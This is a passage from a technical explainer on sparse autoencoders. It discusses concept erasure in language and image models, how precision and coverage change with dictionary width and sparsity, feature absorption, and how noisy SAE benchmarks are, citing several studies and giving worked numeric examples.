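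The SAE had no suitable latent for uranium. All seven latents seemed to stand for nuclear matters in general, and after the edit the model still answered more than a third of the questions it could answer before. These broad latents did less damage to similar subjects than the Harry Potter latents did, possibly because Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose the strength of the edit separately for each concept, balancing removal against side effects. With broad latents, the best balance is probably a weaker edit, so the overlap leads to incomplete removal instead of damage to similar subjects.

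Across the 11 concepts, erasure worked better when a larger share of the latents matched the target (a correlation of −0.72 with the remaining score). MMLU scores tended to be lower when the researchers edited more latents (−0.64). Both figures are rough because there were so few concepts. Ancient Rome is an exception to the first pattern. Only half its latents matched, but the model kept less than 3% of its original score on the subject.

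### A latent for four-legged animals

Image models provide a clear example of a broad latent that several concepts share. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained a single SAE with 10,240 latents on four parts of SDXL, a model that generates images in a series of steps. To erase a concept, they compare matching prompts with and without it, pick the ten latents that differ most, and subtract those latents' contributions as the model generates the image.

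At one point in the model, latent 6223 is among the top ten latents for cats, for dogs and for horses. Its average value on the other concepts is ten to a hundred times lower. In each picture, it responds mainly to the animal's body, so "four-legged body" describes it better than "cat", "dog" or "horse". Like the broad tournament latent, it isn't obviously mixed, but it is a poor choice for removing only horses. Lei and Yao conclude that suppressing it can affect several animals. They infer this from where the latent fires, not from measuring what happens to cats and dogs.

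The general setting for erasure multiplies the subtracted contributions by up to ten, with a limit on the total change. Like negative clamping, this goes well beyond removing the latent's contribution. If several animals share a latent, erasing one this way could also affect the others more than zeroing the latent would.

Suppressing latents also had side effects that seem to come from the rest of the model. When the latents for a horse or a motorcycle were suppressed, the model could draw something else in the same place, such as a person, often with a similar shape. The model fixes the rough layout of a picture early on, and the replacement then fills the space. Erasing a green truck removed the truck but not its colour, which spread into the background.

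### Shared latents or shared knowledge

A model may store general information about matches (two sides, a score, a winner) only once, and use it for tennis, football and Quidditch. Removing that information to erase Quidditch from the model would damage tennis too, whatever the method, so a cleaner latent wouldn't help. But a method that removed only what is specific to Quidditch, such as the names of the balls, should leave tennis intact.

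We can find out how much of the damage comes from the latents by comparing them with methods that don't use latents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report results for several such methods, averaged over the 11 concepts and again given as percentages of the original model's scores. ELM fine-tunes a small set of added weights, while MEMIT changes the existing weights to edit individual facts.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B: concept | Gemma 2 2B: similar subjects | Llama 3.1 8B: concept | Llama 3.1 8B: similar subjects |
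|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 7.7 | 87.6 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 8.3 | 86.7 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 21.2 | 71.1 |
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 24.5 | 58.7 |

PISCES and ELM removed about the same amount of the target knowledge from Gemma, but the model lost 46 points on similar subjects with ELM and only about 16 with PISCES. At least 30 points of the loss with ELM were therefore avoidable. At this level of removal, shared knowledge makes at most about 16 points of damage unavoidable, and the true figure may be lower because PISCES introduces errors of its own.

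On Llama, PISCES and RMU removed similar amounts of the target knowledge and lowered scores on neighbouring subjects by about 12 and 13 points respectively. Only PISCES edits latents, so the simplest explanation is that much of this loss comes from knowledge the subjects share. But two imprecise methods could lose the same amount for different reasons, and the margins of error are nearly five points either way. The figures are also averages over whole sets of latents, so we can't use them to judge the effect of a particular one.

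To switch off a single tournament latent, researchers could subtract its contribution, $f_i d_i$, from the original activation, which avoids reconstruction error. They could then test the model on real tournaments, Quidditch and spells. One control they would need is to switch off random latents that fire about as often and as strongly, to account for general disturbance. Hoang and colleagues used this control in another experiment. Ablating nine latents active in a word-labelling task cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while ablating nine random ones left it at 94% on average.

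The other comparison uses a direction from a classifier trained to recognise real tournaments, with Quidditch and other fictional contests among its negative examples. The researchers would adjust the strength so that both interventions equally damaged the model's knowledge of real tournaments. If ablating the latent damaged knowledge of Quidditch more than removing the classifier's direction did, the extra damage would come from the latent. If both damaged it equally, shared knowledge would be the more likely cause, although the classifier's direction may itself overlap with Quidditch.

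A model trained from scratch without the Harry Potter books would show how well a model can know tennis and other fantasy novels without them. But training one is much more expensive, and the new model might store competition differently from the start, so it would not show what researchers can cleanly remove from a model that has already learned Quidditch.

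## How precision and coverage change with a dictionary's size and sparsity

Someone using an SAE to find or remove a subject has to trade precision against coverage. A narrow latent fires on little outside its concept but misses much of the concept, while a broad one catches most of the concept along with a lot of other text. A dictionary also usually has fewer latents than concepts, so some concepts don't get their own latent. If Quidditch doesn't have one, the SAE still has to reconstruct text about Quidditch using latents for other concepts, which then look less precise.

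Within one latent, the activation threshold controls the trade-off between precision and coverage. In the invented example from the section on measurement, the "sports tournaments" latent had a precision of 49% over all its firings. Counting only values above 2 raises its precision to 77% but keeps only 63% of its tournament firings. Counting only values above 4 raises its precision to 96% but keeps only 20% of its tournament firings.

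### Choosing latents for Harry Potter

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a collection of text contains 1,000 tokens about Harry Potter and that three latents fire on some of them. A latent for the characters' names fires on 612 tokens, 600 of which are about Harry Potter. A magic latent fires on 400 tokens, including 200 about Harry Potter, and a tournament latent fires on 1,650, including 50 about Harry Potter. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that no two of these latents fire on the same token.

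| Latents chosen | Harry Potter tokens caught | All firings | Coverage | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 600 | 612 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Names, magic | 800 | 1,012 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Names, magic, tournament | 850 | 2,662 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

Adding the tournament latent raises coverage by five points but cuts precision by more than half. Someone who wants to read every mention of Harry Potter might accept this, although they would have to check 33 firings for each new mention. It probably wouldn't be acceptable for ablation, because ablating the tournament latent would disturb 1,600 tokens of other text along with the 50 new Harry Potter tokens.

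The F1 score gives a simple rule for when to stop adding latents. For a set of latents,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{concept tokens caught}}{\text{all concept tokens} + \text{all firings}}.$$

Adding a latent raises F1 only if its precision on its new firings is more than half the current F1. The magic latent meets this condition, with a precision of 0.50 against a threshold of 0.37, but the tournament latent does not, with 0.03 against 0.40. F1 gives precision and coverage equal weight, which may not suit the task.

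Precision also depends on how common the concept is. With ten times as much other text of the same kind, coverage would stay the same, but the three precisions would fall to 0.83, 0.27 and 0.04. A set of latents that has high precision on text with plenty of Harry Potter may therefore have low precision on ordinary web pages. The student project behind the Quidditch example chose its 439 latents by their activations on Harry Potter prompts, which favors coverage but doesn't check precision.

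### Which concepts get a latent

The dictionary may not have a latent for the characters' names, although the selection above assumes one. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and studied which concepts got a latent. To look for a concept, they gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents with the highest values on the last token. Claude labelled these latents, and a person judged whether any label specifically named the concept.

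Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often it appeared in text. Often mentioned chemical elements almost always had one, and rarely mentioned elements did not.

The researchers measured this for elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below

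$$\frac{1}{\text{number of alive latents}},$$

where a latent counts as alive if it fires at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, which left about 12 million. A concept therefore needed to appear roughly once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance of a latent. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive latents.

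The smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries have 16,384 latents. If the rule holds for them, a concept needs to appear about once in 16,000 tokens to get its own latent, and Quidditch is presumably much rarer than that in ordinary text. We would therefore expect text about Quidditch to activate latents for sport, magic or names instead of a Quidditch latent. But the rule comes from a different model and from much larger dictionaries, with a million latents or more.

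The rule is somewhat uncertain. The researchers counted concepts by searching for their names, which causes errors for words with several meanings, like "lead". They also trained the SAEs on data much like the model's own training data, so they couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAE's data or in the model's data matters. The test measures only coverage, so a latent could count as the latent for a borough even if many of its weaker firings were on something else.

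Some of the extra latents in a wider dictionary cover missing concepts, while others split concepts that a smaller dictionary already covers. A San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE split into two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the smallest, which seems to be a gain in coverage. Leask found that splitting uses up extra width because it makes the code sparser.

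Newer results also suggest that rare concepts tend to go without a latent. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* uses bird photographs in which very few birds have purple underparts. The method returned four images for this attribute, and none showed purple underparts. Klotz and colleagues conclude that the SAE had too few examples to learn a latent for it.

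Their results also show why coverage is hard to measure in wide dictionaries. With the image model DINOv2, when each attribute could be matched to only one latent, BatchTopK SAEs matched the annotations best at 512 latents and did worse at larger widths. Splitting could explain this, since no single latent would cover an attribute that is split across several. The scores of untrained SAEs rose steadily from 128 latents to 4,096, probably because a larger dictionary has more chances of a lucky match. So a rise in matches with width is weak evidence of better coverage unless researchers subtract the score of an untrained SAE.

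On artificial data, an SAE with enough latents can recover the rarest concepts well. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) presents a training method and tests it on SynthSAEBench with 16,384 latents, one for each known concept. The average F1 on the least frequent quarter of the concepts was 0.95. But even the rarest concept in the standard version of the benchmark is fairly common, appearing about once in 2,000 inputs, or 25,000 times in 50 million training inputs. A concept that appears once in ten million tokens would appear about five times in 50 million tokens of text.

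A reconstruction can include a concept that has no latent of its own if other latents identify it together. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the example of New York City, which could be identified by combining a latent for large non-capital cities with one for places in New York State. A tournament latent and a magic latent might identify Quidditch in the same way. The tournament latent's response to Quidditch would then be a necessary part of the code, although someone looking for real sport would count it as a false positive.

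### What a higher L0 does

Width limits how many concepts can have a latent, while L0 limits how many latents can fire on one token. With a higher L0, a latent can fire on weaker evidence, so we expect it to fire on more instances of its concept and also on more unrelated text.

*SynthSAEBench* confirms this on artificial data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE with an L0 between 15 and 45, on data with an average of 34 concepts present. As L0 rose, the latents' recall (coverage of their best-matching concepts) rose and their precision fell. The best average F1 at any L0 was about 0.88. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 concepts, so latents probably also scored lower because the narrow dictionary made them mix concepts.

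Linear classifiers trained with labels reached a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97 on the 4,096 most common concepts, so the activations themselves don't impose this limit. A single direction and threshold can recognise most of these concepts with few false positives or misses. The SAE is trained without labels and learns whatever directions help it reconstruct the activations.

A low L0 doesn't guarantee precision either, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too low an L0 makes latents mix correlated concepts.

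At the other extreme, a dense code can become ambiguous. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a theorem by Donoho and Elad about when only one sparse combination of directions can produce a given activation. If $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary, a combination of $k$ directions is sure to be the only one that small when

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

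For $\mu = 0.1$, the theorem covers at most five active latents. Real SAEs use far more, so two very different sets of latents might reconstruct the same activation on text about Quidditch. The theorem's limit allows for the worst case, so this need not happen often.

### First letters at several sparsity levels

Spelling tests can show how an SAE's width and L0 affect its latents in a language model. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested 36 SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B on 168,964 tokens that contain only English letters. Each letter's main latent is the one whose encoder direction is closest to the direction of a classifier for tokens starting with that letter. The researchers also looked at narrower latents, such as one for "st", if at least half of the tokens that activated the latent started with the letter.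 The table gives averages over the 26 letters for four TopK SAEs.

| | 4,096 latents, L0 40 | 65,536 latents, L0 40 | 65,536 latents, L0 160 | 65,536 latents, L0 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the main latent | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| F1 of the main latent | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Letters for which the main latent fires on at least half the tokens | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |
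| Chance that the main latent fires when a narrower one does | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Share of the letter's tokens on which only a narrower latent fires | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

At an L0 of 40, the main latent in the wider dictionary is more precise but has a much lower F1, so it must miss many more of its letter's tokens. Narrower latents fire on some of those tokens instead. Typically, 579 latents in the wider dictionary fire mainly where the smaller dictionary's letter latent fires, but together they cover only 75% of those cases.

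Raising L0 in the wide dictionary has the opposite effect. At an L0 of 160, the main latent usually fires along with the narrower ones, but its precision falls by about half. At 640, it fires on at least half the tokens of almost nine letters. The smallest and the densest of these SAEs both activate just under 1% of their latents on a token, but their results are very different, so this share can't explain the pattern by itself.

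The researchers describe absorption, hierarchy and polysemanticity as one relation at three sparsity levels. With latents for "starts with s" and "starts with st", the narrower latent often fires without the general one at an L0 of 40, which is absorption. At 160, the general latent fires on most of the tokens where the narrower one fires, as in a hierarchy. At 640, it still fires on these tokens but also on tokens starting with many other letters, which makes it polysemantic. By analogy, a tournament latent might miss Quidditch at a low L0, fire on tennis and Quidditch at a moderate one, and fire on much of sport and fantasy at a high one.

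This is a useful description of how the firings change, but it doesn't show that the three faults have a single cause. The three SAEs are separate, so the main latent at an L0 of 640 isn't the main latent at 40 with a lower threshold. For this layer, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated the best L0 at about 200 to 250. 640 is far above that, so the 8.9 letters may mostly result from the excessive L0.

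ReLU SAEs don't follow the same sequence. At an L0 below about 50, they had no latent for a letter as a whole. Their closest latents fired on only 9% to 70% of the letter's tokens, and no other latents absorbed the rest.

The absorbing latents also fit poorly into a hierarchy. The researchers found 7,067 of them, and none had even 70% of its tokens within its letter's main latent. In the smallest SAE in the table, the main latent for "s" missed 682 test tokens, and a single latent absorbed 306 of them. Only 56% of that latent's tokens start with "s". The rest have "st" elsewhere, as in "RestController". Its concept overlaps with "starts with s" but isn't a narrower version of it, and the SAE uses the more specific of the two where they overlap.

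Some of the low precision comes from the choice of concept. For each letter, the researchers also found the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. Across all 36 SAEs, this latent matched the letter closely in only 5% of cases. More often, it fired on nearly all of the letter's tokens, but on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has. The latent for "b" fires on "getBean" and "listBox", and the extra tokens often have the letter second. "The letter near the start" therefore seems a better description than "starts with the letter", which supports the view that some labels are too narrow. But no simple description of the tokens these latents fire on had an F1 above 0.65.

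Scores also depended on how the researchers sampled tokens. A rule for the "b" latent scored 0.93 on a sample with fixed numbers of matching and non-matching tokens, but 0.55 on the whole test vocabulary. The second figure gives every token equal weight, however often it appears, so precision in running text could differ from both.

### Requiring two latents at once

Adding latents to a selection raises coverage but lowers precision. Requiring several latents to fire together does the reverse. In the Harry Potter example, no two latents fired on the same token, but real tournament and magic latents might both fire on a Quidditch match. Few of the tokens that activate both would come from tennis finals or ordinary spells.

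In tests on photographs by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, requiring five ReLU latents to fire together raised F1 for one class, a fish called the tench, from 0.45 with the best single latent to 0.77. For first letters, combining the main latent with up to four others raised F1 from 0.19 to 0.30 in the densest SAE in the table, but only from 0.39 to 0.40 in the SAE with the same width and an L0 of 40. Broad latents leave more false positives to remove, while requiring several narrow latents to fire together quickly excludes tokens that do start with the letter.

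Combinations can also cover more concepts than single latents, because a dictionary of 16,384 latents contains about 134 million pairs. But most pairs will never fire together or won't mean anything, and ablating both latents would disturb every text on which either one fires, unless the ablation applies only where both are active. Combinations also aren't always better, since a single TopK latent got the best score for 12 of the 15 image and text classes in the study.

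### Themes in place of names

In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) describe a case where an SAE had something like the magic latent but not the names latent. They wanted to erase concepts from a model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Their method, EMBER, breaks the embeddings into directions that small groups of tokens share, then subtracts the directions for the unwanted concept. For comparison, they passed Gemma 2 2B's embeddings through the Gemma Scope SAE for the model's earliest layer.

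The SAE explained 74% of the variance in the embeddings but yielded usable latents for only four of eight concepts, failing on Harry Potter, Greek culture, golf and heroin. For Harry Potter, EMBER found a direction for names such as Hogwarts, Dumbledore and Voldemort, while the SAE's latents represented themes such as magic and witchcraft.

This was an unusual use of an SAE because Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained on activations inside the model, which vary with context, and not on the fixed embeddings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used five latents for Harry Potter and nine for golf when they edited the same model, so the failures don't mean that SAEs in general have no latents for these subjects.

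Suslik and colleagues therefore also trained SAEs directly on the embeddings. These SAEs had usable latents for all eight concepts in Gemma and seven of eight in Llama 3.1 8B, but they still erased the concepts poorly. They scored 0.41 on Gemma and 0.25 on Llama, compared with 0.72 and 0.79 for EMBER, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how well a method removes the concept with how well it preserves other abilities. An SAE four times as wide for Llama had three to five times as many candidate latents but did not erase the concepts any better.

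On Gemma, the Gemma Scope SAE changed 223 tokens and erased the least, while the new SAE changed 54 and EMBER changed 60, so editing too few tokens doesn't explain the difference in erasure. The researchers conclude that the latents' directions contain only part of what each embedding stores about the concept. Precision and coverage count firings, so they don't measure how much of that information a direction contains. A names latent could fire on every name, and erasing its direction could still leave most of the model's knowledge about those names in place.

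EMBER also had one advantage in the comparison, because it used only tokens from 300 sentences about the concept and 300 ordinary sentences, while the new SAEs had to represent the whole vocabulary. If common concepts are more likely to get a latent, this choice of data would make a direction for Harry Potter names easier to find with any method.

### Whether any method improves both

A better method would raise both precision and coverage without changing the reconstruction error or L0. Matryoshka SAEs come close, since they had the best F1 in *SynthSAEBench*, but their reconstruction was worse than that of other types.

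Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the opposite problem. Their reconstruction was the best of the five types, but their F1 was poor. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased superposition, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better, but their latents matched the true concepts less well. They were apparently using accidental overlaps between directions. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs scored about the same on both measures.

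Dictionaries with equal error and L0 can still be very different. In one comparison on an image model, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that all had an L0 of 32 and explained 95% to 96% of the variance, but the average similarity between matched latents from different seeds was 0.88 for TopK, 0.81 for BatchTopK and 0.67 for Matryoshka. This similarity measures consistency across seeds, not precision or coverage, but it suggests that the choice of method could change the latents considerably without changing L0 or the variance explained. The theorem about rate, distortion and polysemanticity doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the best possible SAEs, and trained ones may fall short.

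SAEs can also have similar purity scores but very different coverage. *D-Scope* (2026) applies SAEs to image generators and measures the similarity of the images that activate each latent. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had nearly equal median scores, 0.225 and 0.234. But the score includes only latents with enough images to judge, which were 75% of latents in the median TopK SAE and 6% in the median JumpReLU SAE. The SAEs also differed in sparsity, so we can't attribute the difference in coverage to their type alone.

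On language models, many tests are too noisy to detect a small improvement. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SAEBench's tests five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. On TPP, which tests whether ablation spares neighbouring classes, the average score with 50 latents was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to tell them apart. With 500 latents, scores fell during training. These results are a reason to be cautious about TPP comparisons between types of SAE, including those in the section on ablation.

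The most reliable test trains classifiers on 113 datasets. When each classifier can use only one latent, that latent must be both precise and inclusive, and an accuracy difference of 0.004 is larger than the noise of a single run. Noise from training is harder to avoid. Chanin also trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three seeds for each. Only seven of 34 measures differed reliably between the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other tests, including common versions of TPP, a different version scored best for each of the three seeds.
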